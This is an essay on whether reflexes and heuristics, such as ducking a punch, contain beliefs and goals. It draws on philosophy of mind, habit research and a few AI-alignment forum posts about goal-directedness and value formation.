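# Do heuristics encode beliefs and goals? Telling reflexes from goal-directed behaviour

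## What are heuristics, beliefs, goals and preferences?

A person sees a fist coming at their face and ducks. Someone who believed the fist was about to land and wanted to avoid it would move the same way, but this movement is over before the person has had time to think either thing. The reflex looks purposeful, and the puzzle is whether it can have a purpose when nothing in it seems to represent one.

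Much of what people and animals do, such as ducking, follows simple rules that respond to a cue and work well most of the time. Observers describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, saying that a moth wants the light or that a driver thought the road was clear. Philosophers of mind ask whether such descriptions are literally true. Psychologists who study animal learning run experiments to distinguish habits from actions aimed at an outcome, and decision theorists ask what an agent must be like for it to make sense to say it has preferences. Their disputes are hard to follow without clear definitions, partly because some terms, especially "heuristic" and "implicit", have more than one technical meaning.

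### Heuristics, reflexes and policies

"Heuristic" comes from a Greek verb for finding or discovering. *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture* (Chow, 2011) traces how the word's meaning has changed since. The mathematician George Pólya used it for the study of how people discover solutions, which yielded advice such as drawing a diagram or looking for a related problem that somebody has already solved. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used it for any part of a program that helps the program find solutions in a reasonable time. A chess program, for example, cannot examine every line of play, so it needs rules that narrow the search, such as considering first the moves that remove or protect pieces under attack.

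The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then applied the word to human judgement. They gave the name "availability" to one shortcut, in which people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found such labels too vague and wanted rules that spelled out every step. In his gaze heuristic, a person catching a ball fixes their eyes on it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant.

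"Heuristic" can mean a rule of thumb for reasoning, a shortcut in a search, or a fast response to a cue. The third sense is the relevant one for the punch. In this sense, a heuristic is a rule that picks an action or a judgement from a few features of the situation without comparing the outcomes of the alternatives. For example, someone who uses the gaze heuristic to catch a ball doesn't work out where it will land or compare different ways of running. A reflex is the simplest kind of heuristic, a fast, fixed tendency to respond to one kind of cue.

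Many textbooks instead define heuristics as procedures that do not guarantee the right answer. Chow's seemingly decisive objection is that hardly any procedure outside logic, mathematics and a few games guarantees the right answer, so the definition would cover nearly everything people do.

Chow, however, would not call a reflex a heuristic. He requires the heuristics of thought to make some use of concepts, so he excludes a person's startle at a loud noise as a "brute reaction or reflex". He disputes some of Gigerenzer's animal examples for the same reason. When a copepod, a tiny crustacean, has two lights in its water, it swims as if each light pulled on it with a force proportional to the light's intensity divided by the square of its distance. Biologists explain this complicated-looking path with one rule, that the animal turns to get the most light on its flat eye. Gigerenzer treats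 such rules of thumb as heuristics, but Chow doubts that a copepod has any concepts and classes its swimming as stimulus and response.

This disagreement is partly about what the word "heuristic" means. Chow himself speaks of perceptual heuristics, such as the visual system's treatment of a gradual change in a texture's scale as a change in depth, and he grants that these involve no concepts. A good reason to prefer the wider usage is that limiting heuristics to users of concepts would partly settle by definition whether heuristics contain beliefs.

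Chow distinguishes three relations a thing can have to a rule, and this distinction is more useful than the label. A planet merely satisfies the rules of classical physics, in that its motion fits them. A person who follows a rule represents it, and the representation helps to explain what the person does. Chow calls the intermediate relation acting in accordance with a rule, where the rule helps to cause the behaviour but nothing represents it. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that reasoning requires represented rules, conceded that some rules must work without being represented, such as those that move a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) along its tape.

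Chow groups reflexes with the planets. That looks wrong, at least for ducking. A pathway from the eyes to the muscles makes the rule "duck when something looms" true of the person, and if an injury cut the pathway, the behaviour would stop. A reflex therefore fits the middle relation quite well. But the rule contains only a cue and a movement, not the movement's apparent purpose of avoiding being hit.

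A policy is the complete mapping from an agent's situations or histories to its actions. If H is the set of histories the agent might have lived through and A is the set of actions open to it, a policy is a function π: H → A. (For an agent that acts partly at random, π assigns each history a probability for each action.) The ducking reflex determines π only for histories that end with something looming. Every agent has a policy, whether it deliberates or runs entirely on reflexes. Two agents can have the same policy but work differently inside. For example, one might calculate each move while the other looks it up in a table. Much of the disagreement about reflexes is about whether beliefs and goals are facts about the policy or about the mechanism that produces it.

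### Beliefs and goals

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, which need not involve reflecting on it. People believe they have heads, for example, without thinking about it. So the fact that someone ducks quickly does not by itself show that they had no belief.

We can better identify a belief by what it does. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something typically causes a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true, and disposes them to rely on it in reasoning wherever it is relevant. The belief that it is raining leads one person to look for an umbrella, another to bring in the washing, and a third to stay in bed. So a belief is a state that is supposed to fit how the world is and that can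 guide many different actions.

"Supposed to fit" is the harder half of that definition. It is usually explained with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A shopper goes round a store with a list while a detective follows and writes down whatever she puts in the basket. If his list does not match the basket, he corrects the list, but if hers does not match, she changes what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. *Direction of Fit* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, calls the direction mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires.

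Philosophers have not settled what the metaphor literally means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) suggests that a consensus is unlikely soon. *A State of Besire* (2021) distinguishes a dispositional reading from a normative one. Michael Smith defends the dispositional reading, on which a belief tends to go out of existence when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the person perceives that it is unfulfilled. Someone who believes a jug is full stops believing it on seeing that the jug is empty, but someone who wants it full still wants that and turns on the tap. On the normative reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Smith's version has the advantage that an observer can check it. However, both readings describe how a state with a definite content behaves or should behave,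 and it is not obvious that a reflex has such a state.

A goal is an outcome that an agent's actions are selected to bring about. The agent may select the actions itself, or a process that shaped the agent may have selected them beforehand. A represented goal is one that the agent has an internal state standing for, and uses that state to choose what to do. The shopper's list plays a similar role, but it is on paper rather than inside the shopper.

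On one theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to go to the fridge, or to the shop, or to ask a friend, depending on where they think mangoes are. This ties desire to belief and to a range of possible means, whereas a reflex has only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a simpler theory, on which wanting something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about. The ducker would then have a desire, but defenders of the simpler theory usually amend it to include belief because it also implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter.

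Even with the amendment, the definition is too broad. Dennis Stampe, another philosopher, described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and who serves that way because he is nervous. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he does not want one.

Cases like these push some philosophers towards theories that rely on several signs of desire together, such as action, pleasure and attention. Functionalists say a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles. Interpretationists say a desire belongs to the whole organism, which has it because its behaviour is best understood that way. For a functionalist, the ducker's desire would have to be a state inside the ducker, but an interpretationist doesn't need there to be such a state. As-if attribution commits the speaker to less than either theory.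 The speaker describes a system by the beliefs and goals that would make its behaviour rational, without claiming that the system represents them. A chess player who says that the program "wants to get its queen out early" may mean no more than this.

### Preferences

A preference involves at least two outcomes, while a goal can be just one. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, contrasts ordinary desires, which mark events as good or bad, with preferences, which compare them as better or worse. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that holds across the situations in which the agent might choose between them.

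The part about situations matters most for telling a preference from a habit. Suppose someone takes the tea when it is on the left, and the coffee when the cups are swapped. Either choice alone would look like a preference for a drink, but the two together look like a habit of reaching left. Some variation is compatible with a preference, though. A parent may be less ready to act for a child's welfare when half asleep than when wide awake, but still care just as much about the child.

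John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, we can work out the strengths of its preferences from how it ranks its options. Suppose the agent ranks A above B and B above C, and we give A the value 1 and C the value 0. We then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, and vary p until the agent is indifferent. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so B is also worth p. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.8, B's value is four-fifths of the way from C's to A's.

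This method doesn't require looking inside the agent, which makes it attractive for studying creatures that cannot report what they want. But it requires choices that are consistent across many gambles. A single reflex provides no such choices, because it links one cue to one response and the agent never chooses between outcomes.

### Explicit and implicit content

Two people put on oven gloves before touching a pan. One does it because she thinks the pan is hot. The other has done it so often that he reaches for the gloves whenever he reaches for a pan. If they both learn that the pan has just come out of the fridge, she won't put on the gloves, but he may well put them on anyway.

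The content "the pan is hot" is explicit in her case because one of her internal states stands for it. He may have no such state, but his habit makes sense only in a kitchen where pans are usually hot, so it is natural to say that the habit somehow contains the information. Implicit content is a belief or goal that people attribute to an agent's rules or dispositions even though no separate internal state stands for it. Theories of implicit representation try to settle whether this attribution is ever more than a manner of speaking.

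Computer scientists use "implicit belief" to mean something else. Hector Levesque introduced this usage in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) because the standard formal models of belief could not deal sensibly with agents with limited powers of inference. As Doyle summarises the proposal, an agent's explicit beliefs are those it assents to readily, and its implicit beliefs are whatever follows logically from them. A cook who explicitly believes that every pan on the stove is hot, and that the copper pan is on the stove, implicitly believes that the copper pan is hot, even if she has never drawn that conclusion. Explicit beliefs need not be complete or even consistent, which makes them more like the beliefs people really have.

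Doyle also distinguishes beliefs stored in an agent's memory from beliefs the agent reconstructs from them when needed. Like Levesque's logic, this distinction starts from a stock of stored beliefs. But the man with the gloves might have no explicit belief from which "the pan is hot" follows, and the same goes for someone who ducks. If a reflex has implicit content, that content does not depend on deduction from other beliefs.

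### Why the answer matters

When we explain an action by a belief, we also imply something about what else the person might do. Suppose someone ducked because she believed a fist was coming. With a little more time, she might also have raised an arm or warned the person behind her, because those actions make sense given the same belief. If a looming shape simply triggered the movement, we have no reason to expect any response besides ducking.

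Judgements of rationality also depend on the answer. Research on heuristics from the 1970s onwards led many psychologists to conclude that people are "shockingly irrational", as Karlan (2021) puts it in *Reasoning with heuristics*. Karlan thinks this conclusion rests on the wrong comparison. People cannot apply the ideal rules of reasoning perfectly, so heuristics should be compared with ideal rules applied badly, and heuristics are often more accurate. One of his examples is Take the Best, a rule that decides between two options on the first good reason that separates them and ignores everything else. It beat six competing methods in tests where people had to predict facts about cities. Karlan is more cautious about judging a city larger because one recognises its name, which he thinks is a good way to guess but a poor way to form beliefs.

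Karlan, however, is writing about reasoning, which he defines as a rule-based move from beliefs and similar states to a conclusion. Both his defence of heuristics and the charge of irrationality he is answering apply only to heuristics that start from such states. For example, someone at the cinema might flinch from a fist on the screen. If the flinch contains a belief that a fist is about to land, this person holds contradictory beliefs and has made some kind of mistake in reasoning. If it contains no belief, the flinch is a useful tendency triggered in the wrong situation, which is not irrational.

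The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if an owl desires a vole, there is a fact about which state of affairs would satisfy that desire, most likely eating the vole soon and not merely possessing it. It is much less clear what would satisfy someone who ducks a punch. The goal might be for the fist to miss, for the person to avoid injury, or only for their head to end up lower. In an ordinary fight these outcomes occur together, but a heavily padded glove can land without doing any harm, and a person can duck straight into an uppercut. Anyone who wants to help the person get what they want has to know which outcome that is, and they can't learn this from seeing the person duck once.

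## Does ducking a punch already involve a belief and a goal?

To argue that a person who ducks had a belief and a goal, nobody has to claim that she was thinking anything. The argument can start from what must be true for the reflex to be any use:

1. The rule "fist approaching, so duck" helps a person only if an approaching fist tends to mean a blow, ducking tends to avoid the blow, and being hit is bad enough to make ducking worth the trouble.
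2. People have the reflex because all of this was true. If fists had always stopped short, or if ducking had never helped, neither evolution nor experience would have produced it.
3. The reflex therefore carries the information that a blow is coming and that ducking will avoid it, and it also carries an aim, which is not to be hit.
4. So a person who ducks has two beliefs and a goal, even if none of them crossed her mind.

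Kent Bach discussed a similar case in 1978, that of ducking to avoid a flying object. Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 18*, discusses Bach's example alongside Harry Frankfurt's question of whether spiders have intentions. Both concern what distinguishes the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it.

The first step is hard to dispute, although "tends to" should be quantified. The second is roughly right. The reflex probably evolved more in response to branches and animals than to fists, so its history may not single out punches, but the argument could still work with a vaguer description of the threat. Most of the problems are in the later steps, which move from why the reflex exists to what it contains, and then to a claim about the person.

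### How likely and how bad

Let p be the chance that the blow lands if the person stays put, and q the chance that ducking avoids a blow that would have landed. H is the harm of being hit, and c is the cost of ducking, such as losing sight of the opponent. Staying put costs pH on average. Ducking costs c for certain, plus p(1 − q)H for the blows that land anyway. Ducking is therefore cheaper when

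c + p(1 − q)H < pH, which simplifies to p × q × H > c.

With q = 0.9, H = 10 and c = 1, the left side is 9p, so ducking is the better choice when p is more than about 0.11.

This makes the belief in step 3 look odd. If the chance of a blow is only just above 0.11, ducking is still worthwhile, but someone who believed "a blow is coming" each time would be wrong about eight times out of nine. At most, we could read into the reflex a belief that a blow is not too unlikely, and what counts as too unlikely depends on H. If being hit were ten times worse, ducking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a blow was above about 0.011. Beliefs aren't supposed to depend on H in this way, because how much a punch would hurt is no evidence about whether it will land.

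A worse problem is that a higher H can offset a lower p. Suppose Rosa and Karim both duck exactly when ducking is worthwhile, with the same q and c as before. Karim thinks each blow is half as likely as Rosa thinks it is, but he minds being hit twice as much.

| What they see | Rosa's p | Rosa's p × q × H (H = 10) | Karim's p | Karim's p × q × H (H = 20) | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
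| A fist coming at the face | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 7.2 | Duck |
| An arm drawn back | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | Duck |
| A hand going up to wave | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.18 | Stay put |

However long we watch Rosa and Karim duck, we can't tell which is which. They disagree about how often fists land, so the difference between them isn't just a matter of units. Doubling both H and c, by contrast, would only change the scale on which we measure the same attitudes.

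The trade-off has limits. Since no probability exceeds 1, ducking is worthwhile only if qH > c, so with these figures a blow must be at least 1.11 times as bad as the effort of ducking. That rules out complete indifference to being hit, but not much else. Halving q and doubling H would also leave the behaviour unchanged.

If p were a belief, we could also measure it in another way, such as by throwing an identical punch at a dummy and offering Rosa and Karim a ticket worth £10 if it connects. Rosa should be willing to pay up to £8 for the ticket and Karim up to £4, assuming they value small sums in proportion to their size. This works because a belief can guide many different actions, including some in which H plays no part. A reflex affects only the ducking, which depends on p, q and H only through their product. For each cue, the reflex determines only whether that product is greater than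 c, which isn't enough to identify the two beliefs and the goal that step 3 extracted from it.

A defender of the argument could correctly reply that p and H had real values in the past, because fists landed with some frequency and being hit did some amount of damage. But we would have to learn those values from the history. The reflex alone can't give them to us, because two populations with very different histories could end up with the same reflex.

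### A feint, a pane of glass and a trained boxer

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a forum essay about AI, defines an agent as goal-directed if there is some goal that lets us predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. We can use this definition to test whether ducking a punch is goal-directed by finding circumstances in which ducking does nothing to prevent a blow, and seeing whether the agent still ducks.

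In a feint, a boxer starts a punch and pulls it short to make the opponent react. If the opponent falls for it once, that doesn't count against the argument, since someone with a real belief would also fall for it. Her tenth reaction is more informative. Suppose she has worked out that only one in twenty of this boxer's left jabs is a real punch. Her p is now 0.05, so p × q × H is 0.45, which is less than c, and she should stand still. If she keeps ducking, her ducking doesn't depend on what she believes about the jab.

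If she stops ducking, that isn't conclusive either, because responses to a repeated stimulus often fade by themselves. A better test would be to tell her before the fight that the left is always a feint and the right never is. If she then ducks only at the right, what she was told has changed her ducking, which is hard to explain without a belief.

A punch from behind thick glass is a clearer case. Here p is zero and she knows it, so no value of H could make ducking worthwhile, but many people would still flinch. *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, another forum essay, has a similar example with a bowling ball. In the usual classroom demonstration, the ball hangs from a rope, and a volunteer releases it from their chin and stands still while it swings back. Conservation of energy guarantees that it won't hit them, but learning this doesn't automatically remove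 the fear.

The essay classes this as a failure to pass a change in an abstract belief on to the more specialised parts of the mind that make predictions. On this view, the flinch comes from an outdated prediction of impact. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, explains such reactions differently. She starts from a glass-floored walkway above a canyon, a modern version of what early modern philosophers called the problem of the precipice. Visitors who step onto the glass must believe that it will hold, but they may tremble anyway. Gendler attributes the trembling to an "alief", an automatic, associative state that she distinguishes from belief.

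Gendler's diagnosis seems better for the punch. The person behind the glass agreed to stand there and would happily let a friend take her place, so nearly everything she does fits a belief that she is safe. The supposed belief that a blow is coming guides only the flinch. It also fails Michael Smith's test of direction of fit, since it doesn't go away when she sees that it is false. This counts against a belief, but something in her may still represent an impact in some other way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and it's natural to say that the person's visual system represents the lines as unequal although the person doesn't believe they are.

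The goal has a similar problem. Suppose a boxer has taken a bribe to lose by a knockout. He wants a punch to land, so H is negative and he is better off not ducking, whatever p is. His head would probably still jerk out of the way, and he would have to suppress the reflex to lose as agreed. If the reflex contains the goal of not being hit, he doesn't currently have that goal himself.

The last case is a boxer whose coach has trained him not to duck, because a fighter who drops his head can't see what is coming next. We can represent this by raising c from 1 to 10. Ducking would then be worthwhile only if p were above 1.11, which is impossible. His p and H may be the same as before the training. If we apply the argument to his new rule, "fist approaching, so hold still and raise the gloves", we get the same belief that a blow is coming and the same goal of not being hit, even though he now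 holds still instead of ducking.

A beginner who ducks and a trained boxer who doesn't could have the same belief and goal, since people often choose different means to the same end. We can therefore infer little from the movement alone. From the outside, the trained boxer looks like someone who thinks the punch will miss, and also like someone who doesn't mind being hit. The slowness with which boxers learn not to duck is better evidence. If ducking came from a belief about what it achieves, a coach could explain the danger of ducking once and the beginner would stop. In practice, beginners can hear this advice, believe it, and duck anyway.

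When the training does succeed, it may only replace one automatic response with another. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe habits as associations in memory between a context and a response. These associations form when people repeat a rewarded behaviour, and the context then brings the response directly to mind. Wood and colleagues argue, against some psychologists, that habits do not depend on goals, even implicit ones. They cite work on animal learning, neuroscience and social psychology, along with direct tests in which habits did not depend on implicit goals. If they are right, a boxer could keep his guard up out of habit without any current goal of avoiding blows. Their evidence is about learned habits, though, so it applies to inborn reflexes only by analogy.

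*Clean vs messy goal directedness* uses the label "sphex-ish", after a genus of digger wasps, for systems whose apparent goal comes from brittle heuristics, which stop promoting the goal when their inputs change a little. The ducking reflex seems sphex-ish by this standard, although it may be less crude than the example suggests. Suppose a person always moves her head away from the fist, ducking under a hook but leaning back from an uppercut. Then "she avoids the fist" predicts her movements better than "she drops her head" does. The more the movement varies in ways that secure the same outcome, the stronger the case for a goal. Even if her reflex is sphex-ish, the person is not, because she can also leave the ring or refuse to fight.

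### Does the reflex state anything?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defends something close to step 3 in *Value Formation*. The post describes a simplified agent that an unintelligent process, such as evolution, improves in small steps. The agent infers the state of its surroundings from what it observes, and it acquires heuristics that each recommend actions based on some part of that inferred state. The process builds in these heuristics because certain actions in certain situations correlate with higher reward, so Ruthenis describes heuristics as essentially statements of those correlations.

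According to Ruthenis, the agent acts as its heuristics specify because it has "a mindless tendency" to do so, not because it knows that its reward will increase. In the model, the agent internally represents the correlations it uses to work out its surroundings, but not the correlation between its action and its reward.

If people are like this, only some of the contents in the argument from the punch have a candidate state in the person. Something has to register the approaching fist, or the reflex would never start, and that state could stand for "something is coming at me". There is no similar candidate for "ducking will avoid it" or "being hit is bad", because the connection from the detector to the muscles produces the ducking without them.

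Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that heuristics reflect historical facts of this form but are not themselves statements. He added that the correlations need only have held in some of the past situations where the agent got reward, and that even this assumes the learning process worked well. Ruthenis asked in reply whether heuristics could be called evidence of such historical facts.

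A biologist could learn from the ducking reflex that things used to hit people in the face, but it doesn't follow that anyone who ducks believes that something is about to hit her. Similarly, someone who knows how trees grow can treat a narrow ring in a trunk as evidence of a dry summer, but the tree doesn't believe that the summer was dry. The ring isn't true or false either, although it could mislead someone if a disease had stunted the tree that year.

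Turner's description also makes better sense of flinching behind glass. If a flinch reflects only the fact that things rushing at people's faces used to hit them, it isn't mistaken, because the glass doesn't change that fact.

A biologist who knew nothing else about the past could infer from the reflex that p × q × H had usually been greater than c, but she couldn't tell whether people had faced frequent light blows or rare severe ones. If the reflex arose as a by-product of something else, such as a general tendency to startle, she couldn't safely infer even the inequality.

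The concession may not matter much for Ruthenis's purposes. The post later suggests that a more sophisticated agent could study its own heuristics and work out what they are good for. Evidence is enough for that, but not for step 4, which says that the person already has the beliefs and the goal when she ducks.

### Whose goal would it be?

The first step is that being hit is bad, but this leaves open for whom it is bad. If evolution produced the reflex, it did so because of how being hit affected the number of descendants. But hardly anyone who ducks is trying to have more descendants, and even a childless man of eighty ducks.

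Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, makes the same point about a moth with deceptive markings on its wings. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving anything. In Boudry's view, the deception ultimately serves the moth's genes, which become more common in later generations if it works, but genes have no conscious intentions either. So the markings can have a clear purpose even though neither the moth nor its genes have that purpose in mind. An inborn ducking reflex could be purposeful in the same way.

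Someone may have a purpose in mind when a reflex is learned, but that person need not be the one who acts. Suppose a crooked coach has bet against his own fighter and drills him to drop his left glove after every jab. The habit serves its purpose only if opponents notice the gap and punch through it, and if a knockout is worth something to the coach. It exists because the coach saw that both conditions held. By the reasoning in step 3, the habit carries the goal that the fighter should be knocked out, and by step 4 the fighter has this goal. But the coach is obviously the one who has it, not the fighter.

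The argument works best for someone who learned to duck from her own experience. If a child's brother keeps hitting her and it hurts, after a while she ducks when he raises his arm. She is the one who was hurt, so any goal behind the ducking would at least be hers. Some philosophers think that a history of this kind can give an internal state its content. But the history explains how she came to duck, and leaves open whether anything in her now represents the blow or the pain. If a local anaesthetic stopped slaps from hurting for an hour, she might well go on ducking throughout.

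### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 4 can be read as a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that ducking would be reasonable for someone who believed a blow was coming and had the goal of not being hit. The strong conclusion is that the person who ducks has this belief and this goal, and ducks because of them.

The first two steps of the argument are enough for the weak conclusion, that she moves as if she had a belief and a goal. This as-if attribution explains why the reflex is good to have, and it predicts fairly well what people will do in an ordinary fight. But many other beliefs and goals would make the same movement reasonable, including a different pair for every way of trading off p against H, and even unrelated goals such as looking at her shoes.

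The strong conclusion depends on a claim about what caused the movement. Donald Davidson held, as Murray and Henne explain, that an action is an event caused by a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. This definition is supposed to distinguish winks from blinks, since people wink when they want to but blink whether they want to or not. Ducking is closer to blinking, although people can learn not to duck.

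Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes a standard distinction between response behaviour, which associations can explain, and genuinely purposive action, which requires a rationalising explanation. Such an explanation shows how the action made sense given the agent's purposes. Reflexes and learned responses to stimuli are response behaviour. The weak conclusion implies that a rationalising explanation of ducking is possible, but that explanation is unnecessary if the link from the looming shape to the muscles fully accounts for the movement.

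One could defend the strong conclusion by saying that the reflex functions as an intention. According to Butterfill, on any standard view an intention represents an outcome and causes an action in a way that would normally help to bring that outcome about. The reflex causes a movement that normally makes the fist miss, but it doesn't seem to represent the fist missing. If it doesn't, "she ducked in order not to be hit" might be true only in the sense that a heart beats in order to pump blood.

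Unlike a heart, the ducker behind the glass probably felt something, but that doesn't settle whether she had a goal, because the feeling may have come too late to cause the movement. Anna Salamon's forum essay *Urges vs. Goals* distinguishes urges, which are concrete emotional pulls that come from fast perceptual processes, from goals, which are things that people tell themselves they are aiming at. It compares this with the difference between what people anticipate and what they say they believe. In these terms, the ducker may anticipate a blow and have an urge to get away, though she doesn't believe that a blow is coming and has no goal of escaping. This is a sensible description of a frightened person, but she could still have a goal in a broader sense, because Salamon's goals involve deliberate, verbal thought and a goal doesn't have to be verbal.

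Asking her why she ducked won't settle the question either. She will probably say, "I thought he was going to hit me." That may be an accurate report of a belief that made her duck. But she may equally have formed the belief half a second later, after she had ducked, or she may simply be giving the explanation that anyone watching would have given.

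## In what sense could a reflex contain a belief or a goal?

A person's explanation of why she ducked is poor evidence of the cause, but she could have had a belief or a goal without being able to report it. Philosophers disagree about what would make this true. The content of the belief or goal might lie in the rules that produce her behaviour, or in a state that she inherited because it protected her ancestors. On some accounts, this state is more primitive than a belief or a goal and has some of the functions of both.

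### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but none of its representations meant anything like that. The example suggests that a description of what a system thinks can be accurate without matching any item inside the system. Dennett later used "tacit" for content built into how a system works, and kept "implicit" for whatever follows logically from its explicit representations, which is close to Levesque's usage.

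Dennett also held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well enough, so he could readily attribute a belief and a goal to the ducker. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions are useful but asks how they relate to what happens in the machine. He imagines several programs that would fit the designer's remark. One considers its pieces in order of value and turns to the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Its programmer, thinking mainly of the middle and end of the game, made it score moves largely by how aggressive they are. Few early moves are aggressive, so the program keeps rejecting moves by lesser pieces and turns to the queen too soon.

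Another program has weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until only a queen move can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out is then really the opponent's goal. He compares the program to directions to his house that tell a visitor to turn left twice, turn right, and stop opposite a blue station wagon. Nobody could work out where he lives without following the directions through the streets or on a map, so the information about the house is partly in the streets.

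The supposed belief that ducking avoids a blow seems to be like this. The reflex connects a cue to a movement, and the movement takes the head out of danger only if opponents punch in certain ways. Against someone who throws uppercuts, it moves the head towards the fist, just as the directions lead to the wrong door once the station wagon has gone.

A program could also contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that this instruction is a belief, though it looks like the best case for one. The program executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces. Unlike the instruction, those representations can serve as premises in its reasoning and can change in response to evidence.

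Cummins gives a similar example about appliance repair. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert simply checks the plug. Because the novice is slower and makes different kinds of mistakes, Cummins thinks it is wrong to say that both know the same thing. On this view, "fist approaching, so duck" is a rule that the ducker's nervous system executes. A retired coach might know the rule and teach it well even though he is now too slow to follow it. A small child might duck without ever having thought of the rule.

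### Why some rules must work without beliefs

The child's reliability doesn't prove that she knows the rule, because following a rule can't always require knowing it. Lewis Carroll's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise shows why. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, retells it with a pupil who understands the premises of an argument, A, and its conclusion, Z, but doesn't see that Z follows from A. His teacher tells him that if A is true, Z is true. The pupil accepts this but still can't draw the conclusion. The teacher then adds that if A is true, and it is also true that if A then Z, then Z is true. The pupil accepts that too, and still can't conclude Z. He lacks the ability to move from accepting some statements to accepting another, and no extra statement can give him that ability.

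Ryle thinks the same problem arises for action. Suppose a person could follow the rule "when a fist comes at your face, duck" only by believing it. She would also have to see that the rule applied to this fist and then act on it. If that required a second belief, about when to act on the first, she would need a third to apply the second, and she would never move. So at some point, one of her states must lead to a movement without any belief about how to get from that state to the movement.

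So behaviour that fits a rule need not come from a belief in the rule. But the regress argument doesn't show where beliefs stop playing a part. They might play no part in ducking, or someone might duck because they believe a fist is coming and want not to be hit, with no further belief about how to turn that belief and desire into a movement.

Ryle was also unimpressed by the suggestion that people who can't state a rule know it "implicitly". A chess player could know every maxim of strategy and still play badly, because he would also have to apply the maxims intelligently, whether he knew them explicitly or implicitly. A similar argument applies to an implicit belief that ducking avoids blows. To explain the movement, we would still need a connection from the ducker's eyes to her muscles, and once we have that, the belief seems to add nothing to the explanation.

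Ryle was writing about skilled performances, such as telling jokes and conducting experiments, whereas a flinch takes no skill. Know-how could still be relevant to whether someone who ducks knows that a blow is coming. Ryle held that know-how comes before knowledge of facts and can't be defined in terms of it. Piccinini and Hetherington go further and argue that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how, which includes knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, and use it to guide action when needed. A reflex that only produces ducking would be a small part of this ability.

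One could still argue that the connection from the eyes to the muscles is itself the belief. We would then need a way to distinguish a connection that amounts to knowledge from one that merely makes something happen.

### One cause behind many responses

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed such a test for language. Most speakers can't state the rules of their language, and Evans asked what it could mean to say they know them tacitly. He imagined a small language in which ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the hundred sentences separately, as if from a phrase book. Another might have one internal state for each of the twenty words, and use two of these states to understand each sentence.

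The two speakers understand the same sentences, but only the speaker with a state for each word tacitly knows what the names mean, because one state explains her understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. Davies generalized this into a requirement that a speaker's internal causal structure match the structure of the theory we say she knows. An injury could reveal the difference, since losing the state for one name would stop her understanding ten sentences at once, while the phrase-book speaker could lose one sentence and keep the other ninety-nine.

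A single ducking reflex fails this test because it has only one response, so a common cause has no set of responses to unify. Saying that the person ducks because she tacitly knows a blow is coming would only rename the reflex.

A family of defensive responses might pass. Suppose a person also blinks, raises an arm, tenses her stomach and steps back, and that a fist, a ball, a falling branch or a sudden shadow can set off any of the five responses. Her nervous system might have twenty separate connections, one from each cue to each response. Or all four cues might lead to one internal state that leads to all five responses, which takes only nine connections. Damage to that shared state would then remove all five responses, although she could still see fists and move her arms. And if she learned to ignore shadows, all five responses to shadows would probably fade together.

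If her defences worked like this, we could reasonably say that she tacitly registers an approaching blow. But the shared cause alone doesn't show that this is what she registers, because a general startled state could connect the same cues to the same responses.

Evans also denied that tacit knowledge is belief. A rat that gets sick after eating a certain food may avoid it from then on. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also avoid it, but she can warn a friend about it or serve it to an enemy, depending on what she wants. The shared defensive state is more like the rat's. It leads to several movements, but they all protect the person, and a boxer bribed to lose can't use it to move his chin into the path of a punch.

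### One state that both describes and directs

Ruth Millikan thinks that many primitive representations have this limitation, because nothing in them separates the facts from what to do about them. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she names them after the Doctor Dolittle creature with a head at each end. Her simplest example is a hen's call when she finds food. Its descriptive content is roughly that there is food here now, and its directive content is roughly to come here and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks directly to the food, without their forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go to the hen.

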